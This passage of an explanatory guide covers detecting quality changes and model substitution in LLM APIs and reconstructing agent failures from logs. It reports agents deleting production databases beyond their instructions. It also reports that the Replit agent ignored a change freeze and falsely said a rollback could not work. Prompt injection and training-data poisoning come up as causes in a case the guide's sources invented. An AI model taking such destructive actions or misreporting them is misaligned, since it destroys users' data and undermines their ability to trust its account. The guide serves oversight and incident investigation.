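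| The software dropped likely words | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Not published |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

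The second fault was easier to recognise because it could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The third fault was in how the software chose words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks at random among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but under certain conditions it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround for a related problem had accidentally hidden this fault since December 2024. Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing that it had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

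Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected this with that day's change to the load. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms on 16 September. After dealing with the same fault in Haiku 3.5, it learned of the problem with Opus 3 from user reports.

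Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still get a test question right. The scores were also noisy, which made small drops hard to see. The company did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems customers used, though it has since promised to. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers.

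A deployer that keeps its own logs does not have that last problem. It could have searched its stored answers for Thai characters in minutes and sent Anthropic the exact requests. It could also have compared platforms, because the second and third faults did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the routing fault was much rarer there, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

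Anthropic's slowness is understandable up to a point. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. A company that fully investigated every burst of complaints would waste a lot of effort, so complaints backed by measurements are much more useful than those based on impressions.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

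Complaints rose again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
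- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations then found a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users again noticed the problems before evaluations detected them. Anthropic started looking into reports in early March, but at first its staff could not reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

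The API itself was unaffected. A company that sent requests straight to the same models, with its own instructions and effort setting, would have had none of these problems, while one that used Claude Code got the new defaults. A notice in the program explained the lower effort, but most users did not change the setting. A deployer should therefore set every option explicitly as well as pin a version.

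### Running the same prompts again

The basic way to notice a change is to keep asking the same questions:

1. Write prompts that resemble the organisation's real work and have answers that a person or a program can mark. Unlike in red teaming, dull prompts are fine, but they must not change.
2. Request the most specific version available and fix the settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.
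3. Run the whole set several times and store the answers and marks. This is the baseline, and it shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
4. Repeat the run on a schedule and compare it with the baseline.

Repeated runs are necessary even at a temperature of zero, because the provider processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculations for any one request.

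How many prompts does a run need? Suppose the model gets 95% of them right, and the deployer wants to notice if this falls to 90%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of runs, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The numerator is 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each run needs 435 prompts. The model would answer about 413 correctly before the fall and 392 after it.

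Smaller falls need far more:

| Correct answers fall from 95% to | Prompts in each run |
|---|---|
| 90% | 435 |
| 92% | 1,059 |
| 94% | 8,158 |

The formula assumes that each run uses a fresh random set of prompts. With a fixed set, the deployer can compare results prompt by prompt and needs fewer prompts. If 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by five points, but about 220 prompts are enough to detect it. However, the deployer might miss a decline in something the fixed set doesn't cover.

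With a 5% false-alarm rate, a deployer that checks every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. If the deployer acts only when an immediate second run agrees, false alarms drop to about one a year, provided the baseline is large enough to be reliable. But the chance of catching a real fall on a given day also drops, from 80% to 64%.

### When 1% of requests go wrong

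If a fault affects only 1% of requests, a run of 200 prompts will include about two affected requests, and has a 13% chance of including none. Even if every affected answer is wrong, an accuracy of 95% would fall only to about 94%, and detecting that drop takes more than 8,000 prompts in each run.

The routing fault in Claude at first affected 0.8% of requests, so a daily run of 200 prompts would almost certainly have missed it for most of August. In the worst hour, when the share reached 16%, about 32 of the 200 requests would have been affected. If half of those answers had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen by nearly eight percentage points, and the run would probably have detected the fault, but only if it took place around that time. Spreading the prompts over the day makes this more likely. Each prompt should also be sent as a new conversation, because otherwise the whole set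 could go to one server, faulty or not.

For rare faults, real use provides a much bigger sample than any test. If 1% of answers were bad, a company that receives 20,000 a day would get 200 bad ones. It can't grade every answer, but it can automatically check each one for characters from the wrong alphabet, code that doesn't run, or a format its software can't read. Fluent but wrong answers would pass these checks. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

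### Comparing answers without marking them

Many prompts have no single right answer, and marking answers takes time. A two-sample test avoids both problems by comparing two sets of text and estimating whether they could plausibly have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to apply this test to language models behind an API. One set comes from the API, and the other comes from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date.

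1. Choose about 25 prompts. In the main experiments, each prompt asked the model to continue a scrap of text from Wikipedia, in one of five languages.
2. Collect an average of ten answers to each prompt from each source, or 250 per pile, with up to 50 tokens in each answer.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the first pile, pairs within the second, and mixed pairs.
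5. Calculate the distance between the piles.
6. Shuffle the answers between the piles at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the sources differ.

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

Distance = average within pile 1 + average within pile 2 − 2 × average for mixed pairs

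Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two API answers in 16, and a reference answer and an API answer in 10. The distance is 12 + 16 − (2 × 10) = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or an added watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the model's text). It detected every swap between models from different families, and about 75% of swaps between the closest pairs within Meta's Llama family.

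Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama endpoints that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model offered by one company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints run by Together AI, one of the nine companies, passed. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that no company saw the results before publication.

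*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results for the test. In smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, no better than the rate of false alarms. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model run by different companies, because they use different software. A company can therefore fail the test without having swapped or compressed the model.

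### Cheaper ways to watch for changes

Chauvin and colleagues calculate that hourly checks of one endpoint with Gao and colleagues' test would cost about $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, while their own method would cost 14 cents. Their method uses the log probabilities that the model gives to the most likely tokens, which some APIs return with the text. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this a few times. It then compares each token's average log probability with the average from an earlier period, using the same kind of shuffling.

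They tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small models, with changes ranging from tiny to severe. Its AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test. The method could detect a single step of further training. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

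They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, most of them for a few months in 2025, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download. They asked four providers about the earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without ground truth, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes. The researchers set a high threshold to limit false alarms, so they may also have missed some changes.

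*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text a model returns. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of them appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send very short random inputs three times each and keep any that produce different answers. They found at least one for 78% of 131 endpoints.

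Each check sends five of these prompts three times. The method has an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 for $67.

They followed 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. In January 2026 the company redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A deployer that relied on the name in its own code would not have known about the change unless it had read the changelog.

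### Is it the right model?

The methods above detect changes over time, so they can't help a deployer that has been getting the wrong model since the first day. This is a particular risk with resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be running a small Chinese model.

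When asked to choose at random, language models favour some answers over others, and each model has its own biases. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these biases to identify a model. They ask it five simple questions, such as to pick a number or a colour, 50 times each. They then compare how often each answer occurs with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per question from the builder's own API. A statistical test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula combines the five. The researchers tried the method on all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four claimed models whose costs they examined, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

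*KBF* (2026) instead identifies a model by asking questions at the edge of what it knows, where even its consistent mistakes help to identify it. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the correct model. With only 16 checks, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

A reseller can make detection harder by replacing the model in only some requests. Zhang and colleagues tested for replacement by asking for random numbers and strings. When 30% of requests went to a different model, their method detected it in 85% of cases on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough in a preliminary test. They also found that the number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests affected, so detecting a 1% share would take something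 like 30 times as many queries as detecting a 30% share.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting substitution when another model answers a smaller share of requests. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings shift these scores across the whole batch, so the method adjusts for the average shift before counting the answers that remain very unusual. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by another model, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 comparisons. The weakest result was for the previous release of the claimed model, served from the developer's own platform. With longer answers, the method almost never detected that release, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

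This method needs the model's weights, so a deployer can't use it to check Claude or GPT. The rank-based uniformity test, an earlier method that *DiFR* (2025) describes, also needs the weights, because it compares one API answer per prompt with about 100 answers from a local copy of the model.

### Honest settings that look like substitution

False alarms are common when a provider runs the right model in a slightly different way. Mei and colleagues therefore set their threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations with different temperatures, standing instructions and repetition penalties. The highest false-alarm rate across 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the right model was 6.9%. When they left out the repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged one model's own developer in 27% of audits.

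Making a test tolerate legitimate configurations can weaken its ability to detect substitutions. Mei and colleagues applied the same list of legitimate configurations to adapted versions of the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' test. Neither then detected any of the main substitutions at a 10% share with 200 requests. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, even Mei and colleagues' own test flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own standing instructions.

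Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings, sometimes only slightly changed, could make the correct model fail. Zhang and colleagues' method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and the researchers attribute this to real differences in compression and software. Such a result is a false alarm for a deployer that wants to catch fraud, but not for one that wants to know whether it can switch providers without retesting its product.

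### From a change to a harm

In an early and widely discussed 2023 study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and reported that performance fell sharply on some tasks, including writing code that ran. Critics objected that the June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The test ran each answer exactly as written, so working code could fail because of the marks. Part of the apparent loss of ability was therefore a change in format.

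The format of GPT-4's answers was itself harmful to some deployers. A company whose software passed the answers straight to another program would have had a broken product in June, while one whose programmers copied the code by hand would barely have noticed. A general test of the model cannot show which of these situations a deployer is in.

The statistical distance between two sets of answers does not measure harm. Gao and colleagues compared it with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate link, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.39). In some cases the distance was large although both versions performed about equally badly, because they failed in different ways. A method that reacts to one step of further training will also detect many changes that no user would notice.

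Using both kinds of test makes sense. A check that costs a few dollars a year can run every hour. If it raises an alarm, the deployer can run the fixed set of prompts, which costs more but shows whether the model's answers on the deployer's own tasks have become worse. If they have, the deployer can search its logs for the affected period to find out whether anyone relied on a bad answer.

The fixed set still has to run on its own schedule, because a fault can do harm without setting off the small check. When the routing fault in Claude affected 0.8% of requests, a check of 15 requests would have encountered it only about one time in nine. Even then, one odd answer in 15 would probably not have raised an alarm, but the users whose messages kept going to the wrong server could tell that something was wrong.

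## Reconstructing failures of office assistants and AI agents from logs

A company that calls a language model through an API usually decides what goes into each prompt, but office assistants and AI agents gather much of that material themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, searches an employee's emails, documents and chats for anything related to a question and bases its answer on what it finds. An agent also runs commands or uses other programs, reads each result and picks the next step, sometimes many times in a row without anyone's approval.

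The last step often reveals little about why something went wrong, because the mistake may have happened much earlier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes a way to report security incidents involving agents, therefore recommends describing the whole path to the failure, including how much freedom the agent had. A deployer can hold five kinds of record that help:

| Record | What it can establish |
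|---|---|
| Prompts, including the company's standing instructions | What people asked the system to do |
| Retrieved documents | What information the model had |
| Tool calls and their results | Which commands the agent ran, and in what order |
| Permissions | What the agent's account or access key allowed |
| Resulting changes | What happened in the mailbox, database or bank account |

The record of changes is especially useful because it usually comes from a system separate from the agent. A cloud provider's event log can show that a database was deleted, whatever the agent reports.

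### Copilot and the confidential emails

Companies that use Copilot can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, these policies failed in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails stored there.

Customers noticed the fault before Microsoft did. They first reported it on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company identified a coding error and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. The fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February.

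The advisory attracted little attention until BleepingComputer, another news site, wrote about it two weeks later. This may be partly because Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a complaint about poor summaries rather than a report of a failed security control.

Nobody outside Microsoft can say how long the fault went undetected. Microsoft dated it from 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether that was the date of a faulty update or of the first complaint. The fault might have existed since Microsoft introduced the policy.

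Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, since the user had written the emails. If so, it was probably only a hazard for most customers. But a law firm that had promised to keep a client's documents away from AI would have broken that promise even if only the email's author read the summary. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or spread within them.

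### What a Copilot customer could check alone

The writer at Office365ITPros tested the policy with a labelled email about an imaginary "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot correctly replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents, but Microsoft had already fixed the fault for that organisation. The fault had affected the organisation earlier, and the writer had not noticed until a reader pointed it out in a comment.

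A test like this only shows whether the policy works on the day it is run. A company that ran it every week, with a labelled email in each folder, would have discovered the fault within a week of it starting. The test takes very little effort, because sending the test email automatically puts a copy in Sent Items. Microsoft has also announced a standard message that Copilot will show when a policy blocks content, which should make the test easier to automate.

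To find out what happened in January, a customer needs the audit log. Microsoft's documentation lists what each Copilot record can contain, including the user, the time, the items Copilot accessed, their sensitivity labels, and details of any policy that blocked access. From these fields, an administrator could reconstruct the customer's exposure:

1. Export the records of Copilot interactions from well before 21 January until the fix arrived.
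2. Keep those in which Copilot read an email with the confidential label.
3. Remove those in which a policy blocked the access.
4. Find the remaining emails by their ID numbers, and ask the users what they did with the answers.

An empty result would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a fault that made Copilot ignore the label might also have affected what the log recorded. These records identify each prompt and answer only by number. According to Microsoft's guide to its monitoring tools, the customer needs further permissions and policies to see the text. Because Copilot acts on the user's behalf, what it reads appears under the user's name (Microsoft, 2024). An administrator therefore has to use the Copilot records to distinguish what the assistant read from what the employee read.

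The customer also has to check the logs before they expire. Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default, so records from 21 January would have expired around 20 July.

### How an agent deleted a course platform

A failure at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, is unusually well documented because its engineer, Alexey Grigorev, published a timestamped account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), in the newsletter alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using the programming agent Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

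1. At about 10 pm, Grigorev started work on a new computer, but the state file was on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.
2. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new items and stopped the process. He told the agent to find the duplicates it had already created and delete only those.
3. He then copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice.
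4. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates individually and proposed using the destroy command instead. This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, but the state file now listed the real course platform. At about 11 pm, Terraform deleted it, along with a database that held two and a half years of students' work.

No alarm went off. Grigorev checked the course website, apparently within minutes, and found it down.

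Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the swapped state file was a more direct cause of the deletion. With the newer file in place, the same command would have deleted only what Terraform had created that evening. An investigator who had the final command but no record of the earlier file changes could easily have missed the swap.

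Grigorev could confirm much of the damage on his own. The AWS console showed that the database, the network and the servers were gone. It also listed a backup from 2 am, but he couldn't open it or tell whether it still existed. He needed Amazon to find out, so he upgraded his support plan to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff confirmed that AWS had received a request to delete everything. They also found a backup he couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

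Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, a program restores a copy of the database and runs a query to check that it works.

### When the agent explains itself

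When Grigorev asked where the database was, Claude answered correctly that it had been deleted. Other agents have given less accurate answers. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database belonging to SaaStr, a business community for software founders, even though SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

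The agent also said it had "panicked", according to screenshots that SFist (2025) describes. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far. If an angry user asks why it broke the rules, the wording of the question already suggests most of the answer. The model may still have the list of its commands, but it has no record of the calculations that produced them.

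A confession can also be too harsh. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder published the agent's explanation (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Other records could confirm some parts of it but not the most interesting one:

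| What the agent wrote | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the data without being asked | The conversation, and the cloud company's record of the request |
| It did not read the cloud company's documentation first | The log of tool calls, which should include any page it opened |
| It broke a rule against destructive commands | The standing instructions |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment | No direct check, though any reasoning it wrote before the command would be better evidence |

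The rule the agent quoted covers only destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a database clearly violates the rule's intent, but the agent's confession made the breach sound more definite than the rule's wording supports.

People's first accounts need checking too. Crane alerted Railway, the company that hosted the database, about the deletion within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and he wrote that his latest usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered everything, Abdelwahab writes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company had separate backups elsewhere, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

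The two accounts also differ on the access key that the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replied that keys with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS could have learned what its key allowed by testing it on a spare project before storing it where an agent could find it.

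### Collect, preserve, analyse, report

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation of an AI system into four phases. Investigators collect the evidence they can reach, preserve it so that they can prove nobody altered it, analyse it to find the cause, and report their conclusions with a stated level of confidence. Ordinary digital forensics has similar phases, but AI adds new kinds of evidence, some of which disappears within seconds.

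The rule for collection is to take the most short-lived evidence first, even if something more durable looks more informative. The paper proposes this order:

| Evidence, most short-lived first | Can a deployer usually get it? |
|---|---|
| The model's working memory on the processor | No |
| The full text given to the model, including retrieved documents | Only if the deployer was already logging it |
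| Tool calls and network traffic in transit | Only if the deployer was already capturing them |
| The memory of the computer running the agent | Sometimes, if the deployer runs that computer |
| Logs of requests and answers | Yes, if logging was on |
| The collection of documents that the assistant searches | Yes, but the contents keep changing |
| The saved history of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | Often |
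| The model's weights | No |
| The training data and development records | No |

The deployer therefore has to capture the most short-lived evidence before it knows there is an incident, while the builder keeps the durable evidence that could best explain a fault in the model.

Repairing a system can change the evidence of what went wrong. While Grigorev waited for Amazon, he started to rebuild the platform with Terraform. This was sensible, since students were in the middle of a course, but rebuilding changes the state file and other evidence. Copying the state files and the agent's conversation to another computer first would take a few minutes. If the evidence might end up in court, the investigator should also record who handled each file and when, and compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

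A hash can't prove which model produced an answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. Without this, a deployer has to trust the version name that the builder reports.

### The adviser that recommended a fraud

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the procedure to their invented financial advice firm, whose assistant not only promotes a fraudulent product but eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. There are five suspected causes, and the firm can investigate three of them largely without the builder's help:

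| Possible cause | What the firm can test | What it needs from the builder |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupted document among those the assistant searches | Whether the behaviour persists without the document | Usually nothing |
| Prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a message or document | Whether the logged text contains such instructions, and what happens without them | Usually nothing |
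| Weak controls on the transaction tool | Whether the permissions and checks should have stopped the transaction | Nothing, if the firm runs the controls |
| An update to the model | Whether the behaviour began on the date of an update | Details of the change, and access to the old version |
| Poisoned examples in the model's training | Only whether other causes explain the behaviour | A search of the training data, and a comparison of the weights with a trusted version |

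The firm first exports its logs and makes a dated copy of the document collection. It can then replay old conversations with the transaction tool disconnected, so that no real money moves. Because the assistant's answers vary from one replay to the next, a single replay proves little. If the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 30 of 100 replays with the suspicious document and in 3 of 100 without it, the document is a major cause. If it still recommends the product in 28 of 100 replays without the document, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the firm should look for other causes.

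In the invented case, the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the logs show that the transaction checks ran as configured. The builder then links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular use. The firm reports high confidence that the training was poisoned and medium confidence in its own reconstruction of the path through its systems. It has low confidence in conclusions drawn from the assistant's outward behaviour, because the model has since changed.

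If the checks ran as configured, the firm had probably configured them too loosely, because an unauthorised transaction went through. The firm can tighten them without the builder, and stricter checks would also limit the damage from any other fault in the model.

The firm also can't prove that the training was poisoned by ruling out the other four causes. Causes can combine, for instance if a poisoned model misbehaves only when it reads a certain document. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a model can give harmful answers while working normally, without any attack. Even the builder's methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The finding is more believable here because the builder blames its own model, whereas a builder that cleared its own model should be questioned more closely about what it had tested.

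The procedure is a reasonable checklist, but its authors have not yet tested it on a collection of real investigations.

### Relying on the vendor's logs

Microsoft, Amazon and Railway each held evidence that their customers could not see. A vendor decides which events to log, which details to include and how long to keep the logs, and it may be investigating its own fault. Vendors' logs have sometimes left out details that a customer would need. Petri reported such gaps in Copilot's records for meetings.

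A customer can test a log much as it tests a policy. An administrator asks the assistant to read a labelled test document, then checks whether the log has an entry with the right user, time, document and label. If the entry is missing, the customer learns about the gap before an incident. It makes sense to repeat the test after major updates, since they may leave a previously complete log incomplete.

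The deployer should also keep some records of its own, because one mistake by an agent can destroy both a project's files and the history stored next to them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a September 2026 case in which an agent deleted the files in under two minutes and also damaged the project's git repository, so the file history could not be recovered. The deployer can route an agent's commands through a program that copies each one to a separate computer before passing it on. The agent must not be able to change or delete these copies.

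The best time to negotiate access to evidence that only the vendor has is before signing the contract. A customer can ask the vendor to preserve relevant logs as soon as it receives notice of an incident, to state which model version was running, and to answer within a fixed time. Crane's case shows why the deadline matters. He went 30 hours without an answer while his customers' clients were arriving to collect cars and he was reconstructing their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

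### How much to record

*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends collecting as much as possible of the text an agent worked from, especially for complex agents, but lists efficient storage as an open problem. For an ordinary office assistant, storage may be the smaller part of the cost. If 5,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, and each request involves 100 kilobytes of text, the logs grow by 10 gigabytes a day and reach 1,800 gigabytes after 180 days. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of that would cost about $36 a month. An agent that reprocesses a long text at every step can produce far more data.

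Vendors' fees and staff time can easily exceed that. Microsoft includes audit logs for its own Copilot products in its standard service, but charges per record for logs of other companies' AI applications. Someone also has to search the logs. A company that never searches the logs it pays for will use them only after somebody else has noticed a problem.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit logging. A full log of Copilot's work would contain a second copy of the confidential emails that the policy was meant to protect, along with anything employees had asked about their health, pay or managers. Anyone who broke into the log could read all of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests leaving sensitive details out of incident reports but being prepared to give investigators more complete logs if a case needs them. It also suggests keeping logs for longer where incidents are more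 likely or could be more severe.

A deployer could log references to the documents instead of their contents, as Microsoft's audit records do. This protects privacy better, but if someone edits or deletes a document, the reference no longer leads to the text the model read. The financial firm could not have tested its suspicious document if it had kept only the file name. Saving old versions of documents avoids this problem without putting another copy in the log.

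How much to log therefore depends on what the system can do. An agent that can delete databases or move money should have a complete record of its commands, permissions and approvals, kept well beyond the time it might take to notice a problem, even if the law requires less. These records usually contain less personal information than conversations do, and they are harder to replace. For an assistant that only summarises an employee's own emails, a company could keep the references for 180 days and the full text for perhaps two weeks, with access limited to a few investigators. In the Copilot case, two weeks would have just covered the 13 days between the first reports and Microsoft's advisory, but an administrator who learned of the fault from the press would have found the text of the earliest conversations already deleted.

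## Reporting a fault: the EU AI Act and voluntary schemes

A deployer that has found a fault and kept the evidence still has to decide whom to tell. British police chiefs knew of the bias in their face search about fourteen months before the data protection regulator did. The EU's AI Act will give deployers less choice about this, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Deployers can report faults in other systems to voluntary schemes.

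### What a deployer must do

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants' credit. The second covers AI in products that other EU laws, listed in Annex I, already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Most office assistants, coding agents and information chatbots probably belong to neither group.

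The European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system:

- Follow the instructions: use the system as the builder's instructions describe, and have competent, trained people oversee it.
- Check the inputs: make sure that any data the deployer controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Monitor: watch how the system operates, on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant information to the builder.
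- Keep logs: store the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that the deployer controls them.
- Suspend and warn: if using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using it and tell the builder or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay.
- Report serious incidents: tell the builder immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

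The duty to suspend and warn applies before anyone has been harmed, so it covers what the OECD calls hazards. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, but this concession doesn't mention the duties to suspend, warn and report.

### What the builder must do

Article 72 requires the builder to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. An event is a serious incident if a fault in the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

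- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The builder must report immediately, and the Act sets outer limits that run from when it becomes aware of the incident:

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
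| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Anything else | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the regulator, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures.

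The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, interprets the third kind of harm narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and "on a large scale". For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights need to be reported under the AI Act, so a cancer that radiology software missed would fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

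The draft has gaps, including several bullet points that contain only an ellipsis in brackets. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026, lists the final guidance as unpublished.

### Postponed to December 2027

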